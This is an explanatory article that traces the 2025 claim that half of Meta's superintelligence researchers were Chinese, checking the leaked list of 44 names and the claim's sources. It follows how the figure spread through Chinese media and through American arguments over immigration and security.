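# The 2025 Claim That Half of Meta's Superintelligence Researchers Were Educated in China

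## Meta's new AI lab and the list of 44 names (June and July 2025)

On 19 July 2025 Deedy Das, a venture capitalist who writes often about artificial intelligence, posted a spreadsheet of 44 names on X. He wrote that they made up Meta's entire "Superintelligence team" and that 50% of them were "from China". Technology sites and Indian news outlets repeated the figure within days. Chinese outlets tallied the list by university and celebrated the result, and American writers used it in arguments about immigration and national security.

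Das credited the list to an anonymous Meta employee and did not explain whether "from China" referred to birthplace, nationality or education. Someone can be Chinese-educated, meaning they have an undergraduate degree from a university in mainland China, without being a Chinese national, and many Chinese nationals earned their first degrees elsewhere.

### Why Meta was hiring

Superintelligence is a loose term for a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. In the spring of 2025, Meta was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Google. In April, after at least two delays, it released Llama 4, its latest large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) says that the release met with little fanfare, and that experts then noticed that the version on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, differed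 from the one Meta had given to the public. This raised the suspicion that Meta had tuned a special copy to score well. Meta also kept delaying the largest Llama 4 model, important Llama researchers had left for competitors, and the company still had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering (Fortune, 2025).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to recover Meta's position in AI through hiring and investment. He drew up a list of researchers he wanted, which the press called "The List". *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars* (Paoli, 2025) describes him approaching candidates in person. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a start-up that labels data for training AI models, for a 49% stake. As part of the deal, Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. He was an unusual choice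 to run a research effort. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) notes that he is not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI scientists might not welcome him.

In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025 (the June memo), Zuckerberg announced the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Wang would lead it as chief AI officer, with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, as his partner. MSL brought together nearly all of Meta's AI work: the teams behind Llama, the product teams, the older research group FAIR, and a new lab that would build the next generation of models. Zuckerberg called the new lab a "small talent-dense effort" and wrote that he was still forming it.

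By late August the small lab was called TBD Lab. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an article in The Verge, quotes Wang calling it "a small team" for training and scaling large models, inside a division of thousands. Journalists have often used "Meta Superintelligence Labs" for both the division and the small lab, and most of what people wrote about the list of 44 confuses the two.

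### The 11 names in the June memo

The memo introduced 11 new researchers, some of whose names were already public. In mid-June, Fortune (2025) had relayed Bloomberg's reports about Jack Rae and Johan Schalkwyk, and on 28 June Fortune (2025) carried another Bloomberg story that named four people leaving OpenAI for Meta. Zuckerberg described each of the 11 researchers' past work in a line or two, such as "co-creator of GPT-4o voice mode and o4-mini" for Shuchao Bi. He didn't give their birthplaces, nationalities or universities, so anyone who wanted to count the Chinese researchers had to look those up.

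| Name | Previous employer | Undergraduate university |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Zhejiang University |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | Tsinghua University |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Tsinghua University |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | In Australia (university not named in coverage) |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | In Britain (university not named in coverage) |
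| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Peking University |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | In South Africa (university not named in coverage) |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Tsinghua University |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | University of Science and Technology of China |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Tsinghua University |

The middle column is well supported. Jackson's tally of seven people from OpenAI, two from DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the voice start-up Sesame matches the person-by-person account in Reuters' *Top AI Talent Poached by Meta in Zuckerberg Quest for Superintelligence* (2025). Paoli counted only five from OpenAI, probably because the memo mentions OpenAI for only five people and identifies Chang and Lin by the products they built.

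The evidence for the universities is less complete. The best check came from The Washington Post, whose article also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). Using LinkedIn profiles, the Post found that seven of the 11 researchers took their first degrees at Chinese universities, four of them at Tsinghua in Beijing. It did not name the seven. Columbia Engineering's *Exploring the Past — and Future — of AI* confirms Zhejiang as Bi's university, citing a former classmate who introduced him at a lecture in June. Since Ren went to Peking University and Yu to the University of Science and Technology of China, the four at Tsinghua must be Chang, Lin, Sun and Zhao. IQ.wiki's *Pei Sun* also lists Tsinghua for Sun, though a wiki of that kind would be weak evidence on its own. NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence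 Team Revealed* gives Bansal's degree. For Pobar, Rae and Schalkwyk, the only source is *Immigrants Power Leading AI Team of Meta* (Singh, 2025), which says generally that the group first studied in China, India, South Africa, Britain and Australia.

The first version of the claim was seven of 11, or 64%, some weeks before Das's 50%. The memo's Chinese names had already drawn what The Star's *Meta’s AI lab is stacked with Chinese talent, drawing attention back home* (2025) called an "outpouring of admiration" in China.

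A later report gave the same number as a count of birthplaces. In a November New York Times article, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, Metz and Tan (2025) wrote that seven of the 11 "were born in China, according to a memo viewed by The New York Times". The memo as Fortune printed it in full doesn't mention anyone's birthplace. Either the reporters saw a different document, or they took only the names from the memo and found the birthplaces some other way. The claim may well be true, since it matches the Post's count of degrees, and counting by surname also gives seven. The three methods happen to agree in a group this small, but none of them establishes anyone's citizenship.

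The claim that all 11 were immigrants circulated at the same time. Bizz Buzz's *Meta's Superintelligence Dream Team* (2025), an Indian business site's report of 2 July, made the claim in its headline and added that every one of the 11 had completed undergraduate studies abroad, though a few lines later it says "most" instead of "every". Singh repeated the stronger version on 6 July, as did Metz and Tan in November. The Post wrote more cautiously that "most people named" had finished their undergraduate studies outside the United States, perhaps only because some LinkedIn profiles list no first degree. "All 11" is probably right, but it has been checked less thoroughly than "seven of 11".

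Metz and Tan's description of the 11 as "educated in other countries" also leaves out later study in the United States. As the Post found, the seven with Chinese first degrees continued their studies there, and many of the 11 hold doctorates from American universities such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

### The post of 19 July

Meta kept hiring after the memo. By 17 July the Reuters list had grown to 17 people: the original 11, Wang and Friedman, and four others, including Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team. Jackson had also noted that three researchers missing from the memo had left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta. The public therefore knew the names of about 20 recruits when Das published a list of 44 on 19 July.

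Das was then a principal at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which promoted him to partner that September, according to its *Celebrating Deedy Das’ Promotion to Partner* (2025). He had earlier worked as an engineer at Facebook and Google and helped to build the AI start-up Glean. Slush's *Deedy Das*, a speaker profile for a technology conference, credits his posts on technology, AI, start-ups and immigration with more than 750 million views. Reporters already used him as a source on Meta's recruiting, and Fortune had cited him in June on researchers who turned Zuckerberg down. According to INSEAD's *Deedy Das*, he also co-led a $100 million fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic, a rival from which Meta was recruiting. Nothing suggests that this tie shaped the list, but it is relevant to what he writes about Meta's pay.

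His post, which Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reproduced, promised a "detailed list of all 44 people" and gave these figures:

- 50% from China
- 75% with PhDs, and 70% researchers
- 40% from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale
- 20% at level 8 or above, a senior grade on Meta's internal job ladder
- 75% first-generation immigrants

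These percentages are all multiples of five, and most cannot be exact. For example, 40% of 44 people is 17.6, so Das must have rounded. If he rounded to the nearest five, "50%" could mean 21, 22 or 23 people.

Das also counted everyone on the list, and by his own figures about 13 of the 44 were not researchers. If 22 of the 44 came from China, they could include anywhere from 9 to 22 of the roughly 31 researchers. The popular paraphrase, that half of Meta's superintelligence *researchers* are Chinese, is a different claim, and his percentages alone cannot support it.

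None of the early English-language articles described the spreadsheet column by column. Das's summary implies that he had each person's job, grade and previous employer, along with some record of education and some indication of origin. Sohail wrote in *Meta's Superintelligence Team Currently Comprises Of 44 Employees* that most of the 44 had been at Meta for less than a month, so the spreadsheet may also have included start dates. It is unclear from this coverage whether the Meta employee recorded where people came from or Das inferred it from names and universities. An internal record of nationality would be much stronger evidence for the 50% figure than an outsider's guess.

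It is also unclear which group the 44 belonged to. MSL employed thousands, so they were only part of it. The list fits the new lab for next-generation models better, but it was not limited to star researchers. It included staff from Scale, some of whom Meta had hired after investing in the company, and Hammad Syed, a founder of the voice start-up PlayAI, whose entire team was moving to Meta.

Das ended by saying that each of the 44 was "likely" getting $10 million to $100 million a year. He gave no source for this guess, which would put the total between $440 million and $4.4 billion a year. Some offers were very large. The Post cited a Bloomberg report of a multiyear contract worth $200 million for the former head of Apple's models team. But Zuckerberg had said days earlier that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate", and no one has produced evidence that a PlayAI founder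 or a Scale engineer earned sums that large.

### The first days of its spread

News sites soon reworded "from China." Neowin, a technology news site, put "50% Chinese talent" in its headline and wrote of "Chinese or Chinese-origin researchers" in the body. By the last paragraph it was calling them "Chinese nationals" whose presence might worry Congress and the Trump administration, though the article had added no new information to support the change. Sohail, writing for the hardware site Wccftech, moved from "hailing from China" to "of Chinese origin" and also predicted trouble with the administration. The security concerns that American commentators would later develop at length were therefore present almost from the start, and Neowin based its version on a claim about citizenship that Das had not made.

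Indian outlets focused on how few Indians were on the list. NDTV, a large Indian broadcaster, ran the story under the words "Only 2 Indians Make The Cut". *Meta Hires 44 for AI Superteam, Only 2 From India* (Singh, 2025), published on 21 July, took a similar angle and described the low number as surprising given India's growing weight in technology. The two were Bansal and Syed. Both outlets counted people of Indian origin. Counting by first degree would give the same result for these two, since both had studied at Indian institutions.

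Some coverage also weakened or dropped the caveats. NDTV kept "allegedly" and "reportedly", and Inshorts' *List claims to reveal names of 44 people in Meta's Superintelligence team* expressed doubt in its headline and cited the anonymous source in its first sentence. Singh, however, called the spreadsheet a "leaked organizational chart", said that Zuckerberg had handpicked the team, and presented Das's guess about salaries as what the members were "reportedly earning". The human-resources site SightsIn Plus went furthest, with a headline saying that Meta itself "reveals" its 44-member team.

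Meta had revealed nothing of the kind. No public confirmation or denial of the list from the company can be found, and no report that it declined to comment. Neowin and Sohail noted that the pay figures were unconfirmed, but neither they nor the Indian outlets quoted Meta on the names or the percentages. In June, Meta had declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the four hires from OpenAI. It did announce an individual appointment about a week after Das's post, when it named Shengjia Zhao, one of the original 11, as the group's chief scientist, as reported by Wagner (2025) in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*.

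## How accurate the figure of one half is

Das did not define "from China", but a Chinese newspaper did so within days. Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, published *Meta创建超级智能实验室 半数人才或来自中国* (胡, 2025), a short report whose headline says that half of the lab's talent "may" come from China. Its reporter, Hu Dingkun (胡定坤), counted people as coming from China if they had earned their bachelor's degrees at Chinese universities. By that definition 21 of the 44 qualified, slightly under half. 胡 also gave figures for two kinds of job:

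| Group on the list | People | With a Chinese first degree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 21 | 47.7% |
| Research scientists | 31 | 18 | 58.1% |
| Software engineers | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The last row follows by subtraction. The 18 scientists and three engineers account for all 21 people with Chinese first degrees, so none of the other nine people can have had one.

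It is therefore right, allowing for rounding, to say that half the team was educated in China, but half is too low for the researchers, since nearly three in five of the research scientists were Chinese-educated. Das's percentages alone were consistent with anything from 9 to 22 Chinese researchers, and this count gives 18. The share for the whole list falls below half only because just three of the other 13 people had Chinese degrees. The 75% for software engineers means very little, because there were only four of them and a single different hire would have made it 50% or 100%.

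Das also wrote that 75% of the 44 researchers, or about 33, were first-generation immigrants. If all 21 researchers educated in China were immigrants, they made up nearly two-thirds of the immigrants on the list, and roughly 12 immigrants came from other countries.

The newspaper's count shows that Das summarised the leaked list mostly fairly, but it cannot confirm that the list was genuine, because Hu worked from the same list. Das's figures of 50% from China, 70% researchers and 20% from DeepMind all match the newspaper's numbers (21, 31 and 9 people) when rounded to the nearest 5%. His figure of 40% from OpenAI is slightly high, since Hu found 16 people, or 36%, which would round to 35%. The two may have classified someone with several past employers differently, or Das may have rounded up.

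Outside reporting partly supports the OpenAI number. On 26 July, Wagner wrote that "more than a dozen" former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in two months, which is compatible with 16. A month later, *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* put the reported number at "as many as 10". Journalists were still unsure how many people Meta had hired from OpenAI, let alone where all of them had gone to college.

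### Checking the names

胡 did not name the 21. Seven of them are presumably the Chinese-educated researchers in the June memo. The other 14 are harder to check, and even a well-known researcher can be hard to classify.

Tech Buzz China's *SUN Pei (孙培)* (2026), an entry in an online directory of Chinese AI researchers, almost certainly combines two men with the same romanised name. It gives Pei Sun a Tsinghua bachelor's degree, a master's from Carnegie Mellon and a career at Google that began in 2011, but it also lists him as an associate professor in Tsinghua's psychology department. The entry is labelled "Needs research". If the directory mixed up two people's jobs, it could have mixed up their degrees as well. The Washington Post's count of Tsinghua graduates in the June memo provides a separate check for Sun, but most of the 44 have no such check.

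新智元, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, went through the list person by person, and the business site 36Kr republished its account in English. 新智元 counts Michael Zhang and Qingqing Huang as from China but lists no Chinese degree for either. They may well have been born in China or have Chinese parents, but neither would qualify them for a count based on first degrees. The newspaper's phrase, 中国高校 ("Chinese universities"), is also ambiguous because it could include universities in Hong Kong, which a count limited to mainland China would leave out.

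Each person on the list accounts for 2.3 percentage points. If the newspaper misclassified two people, the true share would be between 43% and 52%. "About half" would still be a fair description, but the errors could change whether people educated in China were a majority.

A heading in the same account puts alumni of Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, at half. This cannot mean half of the 44, which would be 22 people, because only 21 had a first degree from any Chinese university. If the list included everyone from the June memo, at least two of those 21, Shuchao Bi and Jiahui Yu, earned theirs at other Chinese universities, so Tsinghua and Peking could account for at most 19 people, or 43% of the list.

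The heading makes sense only if it means half of the Chinese group, or 10 or 11 people. The June memo lists five of them, four from Tsinghua and one from Peking, so five or six of the remaining 14 would have to come from the same two universities. That is plausible, but it would make Tsinghua and Peking graduates about a quarter of the team, whereas someone who read the heading quickly would think they were half.

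### What "Chinese" meant in each retelling

Writers who repeated the figure used at least four definitions of the group, often without noticing the change. 胡 counted people educated in China. Metz and Tan, in The New York Times, counted people born in China, but their figure of seven out of 11 referred to the June memo, not Das's list. A report on Yu by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), counted seven 华人 (people of Chinese descent, whatever their nationality) among the same 11. Neowin described Das's half as "Chinese nationals".

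The first three definitions happened to agree for the 11 people in the memo, but there is no reason to expect them to agree for all 44. Counting by descent would add any Americans, Canadians or Singaporeans with Chinese parents, so it should give the largest number. Counting by birthplace would add people who left China as children or went abroad for college. It could also remove a few people who came to China from abroad to attend university.

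Citizenship is the hardest to infer and the most likely to give a number well below 21. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and under its Nationality Law people who settle abroad and take another citizenship automatically lose their Chinese one. Someone who finished a bachelor's degree in Beijing in the 2000s, took a doctorate in California and then spent ten years at Google may have become an American citizen, but a list of universities can't show this. Neowin's version is therefore the only one of the four without evidence, and it also matters most for arguments about security.

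### Who was missing from the list

A more basic problem is that nobody outside Meta knows which group the list covered. Two names make it hard to accept Das's description of it as the whole "Superintelligence team".

The list omits Ruoming Pang, the former head of Apple's AI models team, although Reuters had already named him as a recruit. It includes Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning who had worked at Meta for more than a decade. LeCun belonged to FAIR, the older research group, and had not been hired for the new lab. When Meta made Zhao chief scientist a week later, a person familiar with the matter told Wagner that LeCun would keep the same title within FAIR.

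If the list was meant to cover all of MSL, LeCun belongs on it, because the June memo had placed FAIR inside the division, but thousands of other people are missing, including the rest of FAIR. If it was meant to cover only the small lab that became TBD Lab, its length is more believable, but LeCun should not be on it. The list may instead have shown people close to Alexandr Wang in Meta's reporting structure. That would explain why LeCun is on it, since by Wagner's account he would report to Wang, and perhaps why it includes employees from Wang's old company, Scale. It would not explain why Pang is missing.

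These two errors barely affect the percentage. According to 环球网's *7个月前才被挖角,传Meta旗下AI“大将”跳槽OpenAI* (2026), Pang graduated from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Princeton, so he would presumably count as Chinese-educated. LeCun studied in Paris. Adding Pang and removing LeCun would leave 44 people, 22 of them with Chinese first degrees, which is exactly half. Pang's omission casts more doubt on the claim that the list is complete, since an employee who left out someone so prominent could easily have left out less famous people too.

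A much more serious problem is that the list covers only a small part of the division. Sohail treated the 44 people on it as the staff of Meta's "Superintelligence Labs". Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the 44 would be about 2% of MSL. In October 2025 Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from the division, more than 13 times the number of people on the list. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that the cuts did not affect TBD Lab, which held many of the highly paid recent hires. Nobody has published figures on where the rest of the division studied, so the list cannot support a statement such as "half of Meta Superintelligence Labs is Chinese". The list was also a very unusual sample, drawn largely from people Meta had just recruited from a few rival companies.

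### How quickly it went out of date

Zhao's promotion came first. It changed his title more than his work, since Zuckerberg said Zhao had been the group's "lead scientist from day one". But it formally put a Tsinghua graduate in charge of the lab's science, which a headcount would not show. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) later cited a Financial Times report that Zhao had threatened to leave.

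The Decoder's headline referred to other people. In late August a Meta spokesman, Dave Arnold, confirmed to The Verge that Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab within weeks of joining. News reports had also named Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal as departures. The Decoder understood Arnold to mean that these two had belonged to the wider superintelligence organisation and not the core team, a distinction it dismissed as public-relations hair-splitting. According to The Verge's account of the same statement, however, the two had never started in roles with the lab.

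This affects any count of the lab's members, because reporters had been treating people as members who, according to Meta, had never worked there. With so many new arrivals, a roster from that July could easily have mixed people who had started work with people who had only accepted an offer. In the same weeks, Meta paused most hiring across MSL and reorganised it into four teams: TBD Lab, FAIR, a product group and an infrastructure group. It also dissolved a unit called AGI Foundations and spread its staff among the four teams. By the end of August, the organisation that the anonymous employee had described no longer existed in the same form.

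Senior people continued to leave in 2026. In February an OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that the company had hired Pang, seven months after he moved from Apple to Meta. 环球网 says that OpenAI had pursued him for months. In August, Yu announced that he was leaving to start a company. 智东西 credits him with helping to set up TBD Lab and leading its work on multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. Its article mentions the 11 people in the June memo and immediately afterwards says that Yu and Pang have both left, which could give the false impression that Pang was one of the 11.

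Meta also hired new people after June 2025. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the lab's first year by the research firm SemiAnalysis, names seven notable research and engineering hires. Andrew Tulloch, Joshua Gross, Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu had been founders or early employees of the start-up Thinking Machines, while Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun came from OpenAI. The review gives no breakdown by nationality or education, and guessing their backgrounds from their surnames would repeat the guesswork that confused the original figure. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that Tulloch was leaving, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse family of models.

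No newer count of the lab's researchers by origin seems to have been published. When 智东西 reported Yu's departure in August 2026, it still used the figure of seven out of 11 from the June 2025 memo, which was almost 14 months old by then.

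## How Chinese media told the story

Chinese admiration for Meta's recruits began about two weeks before Das posted his list. In early July 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the reaction to the June memo, and The Star in Malaysia also ran the story. The South China Morning Post attributed the excitement to the "prominent Chinese names" in Zuckerberg's announcement. Its headline described the admirers as "back home" in China, which the recruits with Chinese degrees had left years before.

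The idea of a Chinese half also predates Das's list, which gave writers a number for something they were already saying. On 17 July, two days before Das's post, the Shanghai newspaper IT Times wrote that Chinese people hold up "half of the sky" in AI. The phrase adapts a Mao-era slogan, that women hold up half the sky, which almost any Chinese reader would recognise. It is a figure of speech for an indispensable contribution, not a count. The best-known tally at the time, seven of the memo's 11, was well above half.

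Chinese outlets treated the list very differently. 新智元, the AI outlet whose person-by-person account included people with no Chinese degree, presented it as proof that Jensen Huang was right. Huang, the Taiwan-born American who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

Science and Technology Daily was more restrained. Hu's report, which the Global Times website carried on 24 July, uses "may" in its headline and never mentions Huang. It gives two sentences of figures on the Chinese share and spends much more space on money and on American companies poaching each other's staff. OpenAI, for instance, hired researchers from Tesla and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after losing people to Meta. The report ends with the American investor Mark Cuban predicting that the AI giants will pay to lock up people and intellectual property just to keep them from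 rivals.

Even this report's text is less hedged than its headline. It uses "may" once more near the top, then states as fact that 21 people on the list come from China. It also repeats Das's guess about everyone's pay without his "likely".

### What Jensen Huang said

Huang gave the 50% figure at least three times in 2025, twice before Meta's new lab existed. The earliest of the three was at the Hill & Valley Forum, a Washington meeting of technology investors and politicians, where Jacob Helberg asked him what the American government had to do to win the AI race. Huang answered that a competitor must first understand its own strengths and weaknesses, then asked the audience to remember who the world's AI researchers were.

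A Chinese transcript dated 8 May, Roger's Note's *Jensen Huang 於 Hill & Valley Forum 2025 的訪談逐字稿* (2025), translates Huang's "Chinese" as 華人 (华人 in simplified characters), a broad term for people of Chinese descent. A translator could as easily have chosen 中国人, which usually suggests people from China or its citizens. The transcript was probably machine-made, since it has a stray Russian sentence in the middle, so the word may not have been chosen with any thought about what Huang meant.

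The version that spread in China dates from 19 May 2025, when Huang was in Taipei for the Computex trade show. Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* (2025) reports that Chinese publications widely echoed the line, but conflates it with his keynote speech there. Huang said it in a conversation just after the keynote, which Stratechery published as *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025).

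Huang was arguing against American export controls. Washington had recently stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy earlier restrictions. Huang said the ban had forced a write-off of $5.5 billion and cost Nvidia another $15 billion in sales. He also thought the ban was futile: "50% of the world’s AI researchers are Chinese", he said, and the United States was not going to hold them back. Dao Insights points out that the lost sales were part of his motive. That doesn't make the number wrong, but he gave no source for it, either then or when he repeated it on 3 December at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

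It is also hard to tell whom he was counting. In the Stratechery interview, he first used the figure to show how well China was doing. Moments later he mentioned researchers "from China" at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and later he described China as the market "where 50% of the developers are". In December he listed the researchers among the strengths of China's own AI industry and predicted that China would use them to build a complete set of AI technology without American help.

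Huang had used his figure, that half of AI researchers are Chinese, to show what China could do without American chips, but 新智元 supported it with people who work for an American company. Huang's argument about export controls depended on researchers who are building China's industry. A Tsinghua graduate at Meta isn't one of them, though they might count among the half who are Chinese by origin. In the same interview, Huang had also played down the national label: "These are not Chinese AI researchers, they’re world-class AI researchers."

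The comparison would be unreliable even with a single agreed definition. If the 44 people were a random sample of the world's AI researchers, the 21 educated in China would give a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 62% for the share of all AI researchers educated there.

The researchers on Meta's list were far from a random sample, and the list leaves out researchers working in China, nearly all of whom are presumably Chinese. If 30% of the world's AI researchers worked in China and half of the rest were Chinese, as on Meta's list, the worldwide share would be 65% (the 30% in China plus half of the remaining 70%). So if Meta's team were typical of laboratories outside China, that would suggest Huang's figure was too low.

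### "Asian Intelligence"

On 25 August the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, published a translation of an article from Singapore's Straits Times. *新加坡媒体:AI=亚洲智能?* (加雷卡尔, 2025) begins with four researchers who left OpenAI for Meta and observers who noticed that all four had Chinese names. (加雷卡尔 is the Chinese form of the surname Garekar.) The translation calls the researchers 中国人, the narrower of the two words for "Chinese", although the only evidence given at that point is their names.

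The title's pun, that AI stands for "Asian Intelligence", came from a social media post by Damien Ma, who directs the think tank at the Paulson Institute, an American organisation concerned with relations with China. Ma presented it as someone else's witty remark. He also told the newspaper that, as he understood it, about 75% of the talent in Meta's superintelligence lab was foreign and that most of those people had Chinese ancestry.

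Ma's 75% figure may well repeat Das's estimate, since it matches his figure for first-generation immigrants and Ma gave no other source in the article. The Chinese text describes the 75% as 外籍人士, people of foreign nationality, so either Ma or the translator may have changed a claim about immigration into one about nationality.

Ma said there was some scattered data on AI researchers moving between China and the United States, but it was hard to draw clear conclusions from it. He was confident only that most of America's AI talent was foreign, whether Chinese or from elsewhere, and that this would not change soon.

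The Global Times included that caution in the body of its article but wrote a more confident headline. The Straits Times headline had said that Chinese talent was driving American AI, "but for how long?" The Global Times kept the claim in its own headline and dropped the question, though the first line of its article gives the original title.

These articles also used labels loosely. 清北华人 is shorthand for people of Chinese descent who studied at Tsinghua (清) or Peking University (北). Neither 胡 nor the translation of 加雷卡尔 uses it. 胡 wrote 来自中国 ("from China") in July 2025. The August translation uses 中国人 for the four researchers and 中国血统 ("Chinese ancestry") for Ma's estimate. A year later, 智东西 used only 华人 ("ethnic Chinese").

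### Who gets the credit

Chinese writers attributed the success to mathematics training, hard work and the small, selective undergraduate programmes that some universities run for their strongest students. The best known is Tsinghua's Yao Class in computer science. Huang gave a similar explanation in December, when he told the CSIS audience that China had a large population of highly qualified students and that its people "work incredibly hard". He also thought that "nine out of the 10 top science and technology schools in the world" were now Chinese, though he named neither the schools nor the ranking.

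Any of this may be true, but a list of successful people is poor evidence for it. To show that mathematics training made the difference, a writer would need to compare people who had the training with similar people who did not, but everyone on Meta's list had already succeeded. Tsinghua and Peking also choose their students from the highest scorers in a very competitive national examination, so their graduates would probably do well even if the teaching were ordinary. Knowing someone's university doesn't reveal whether they attended one of its elite classes, and nothing in Das's summary of the list measures hard work.

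American universities can also claim some of the credit. 加雷卡尔 describes a two-stage pattern in which young Chinese scholars take a rigorous first degree at home, then go to the United States for a master's degree or doctorate and stay. By the time Meta hired them, they had also spent years at companies such as Google and OpenAI. Counting by first degree gives all of the credit to the first stage, and it made a far more exciting headline in Beijing than a count by doctorate, which would have given much of the credit to American universities.

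### Pride and loss of talent

The same facts support a much gloomier story, in which China educated these researchers and the United States got their best work. 胡 doesn't raise this possibility, although he was writing for a newspaper of the science ministry, which might be expected to care about it. He described Meta as taking people from OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI, and didn't treat China as a competitor for them.

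He was right on the narrow facts. A researcher's move from OpenAI to Meta does not reduce the number of researchers in China. If there was a loss, it came earlier, when students who had gone abroad for graduate school decided not to return. 加雷卡尔 cites a January 2025 US government report which found that people without US citizenship earned about half of the country's master's degrees and doctorates in AI-related fields, and that nearly 80% of them stayed. These figures cover all nationalities, but they are better evidence about a loss of talent than Meta's list is, because they include ordinary graduates as well as famous ones.

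Even the 80% figure doesn't prove that China lost what America gained. Some of these people became leading researchers because of the doctorates, colleagues and computing power they found in the United States, and they might have achieved less in China. The strength of this argument depends on the research opportunities available in China, which had been changing. 加雷卡尔 quotes a Singaporean technology analyst in New York, whom the translation calls 赛琳娜 (Selina), as saying that China's leading laboratories now compete with American ones in the research they can offer. She also thought national pride and state funding were drawing people back. According to the article, Chinese students in the United States also faced the threat of cancelled visas and frozen funding.

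If she is right, the loss becomes harder to dismiss each year, because researchers who stay in America are turning down better jobs in China than before. The list of 44 would also reflect older choices, since most of those with Chinese degrees would have left China well before DeepSeek and its rivals could offer them comparable work.

The 2026 case of Wu Yi fits the gloomier story better than that of anyone on the original list. According to a report that April, Tsinghua removed his faculty page after he joined Meta. The researchers in the June memo had moved between companies in the West, whereas Wu left a post at a leading Chinese university, which lost a teacher as well as a researcher. But the deleted page is weak evidence of official anger, because universities routinely remove the pages of staff who leave. It would be stronger evidence if Tsinghua had criticised him or kept the pages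 of others who left at the same time.

The older, admiring tone was still there in August 2026, when Jiahui Yu left Meta to start his own company. 智东西's headline calls him a 华人 AI star whom Zuckerberg had poached for 700 million yuan, about $100 million. The article says only that he was "very likely" among those who received such a package, and it quotes a Meta spokesman saying that only a few leadership posts paid that much. It also repeats a social media joke that Real Madrid paid $80 million to take Cristiano Ronaldo from Manchester United and Meta paid $100 million to take Yu from OpenAI. Yu said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but did not disclose what it was.

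## How the figure entered American arguments over immigration and security (July 2025 to 2026)

American writers who cited the list directly mostly wanted the United States to admit more skilled foreigners, or to select them better. Others saw a risk of espionage in the same figure. When Congress and the Trump administration took up the question of foreign staff at AI companies in 2026, they relied on other evidence.

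### The case for admitting skilled workers

City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, made the most detailed argument based on the list. It described Meta's team as 11 Americans and 33 foreign-born members, "21 of them Chinese", and added that 28 of the 36 people who joined in 2025 were immigrants. The 33 foreign-born members make up 75% of the team, which matches Das's figure. The 21 matches Hu's count of people with first degrees from China, so City Journal may have treated a Chinese degree as proof of Chinese origin. It also contrasted "Americans" with the "foreign-born", although an immigrant who has become a citizen is both.

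City Journal argued that American talent alone must be insufficient at the top of the field, because a company with almost unlimited money had looked for the best researchers and hired mostly immigrants. The United States can attract such people, but its visa system doesn't select them by ability. The main route for skilled workers is the H-1B, a temporary work visa. The government had recently received between 300,000 and 800,000 applications for the 85,000 visas available to companies each year, and it chose among qualified applicants by lottery. No more than 7% of skilled-worker green cards, which give permanent residence, can go to applicants from any one country, so people from China and India wait much longer than equally qualified people from small countries.

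City Journal calls for Congress to abolish the country limit and for the government to award H-1B visas to the applicants with the highest pay offers. It cites Jeremy Neufeld of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who estimated that ranking by pay would raise the programme's economic benefit by 88% over ten years without adding visas. It opposes the $100,000 application fee that the Trump administration announced in September 2025, because the fee would make the visas uneconomical and would apply to universities, which are exempt from the annual cap.

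Ranking visa applicants strictly by pay would give a visa to anyone with an offer worth tens of millions of dollars, but it might have turned away some of Meta's recruits earlier in their careers. Many had come to the United States years before as graduate students and presumably needed their first work visas when they were earning much less.

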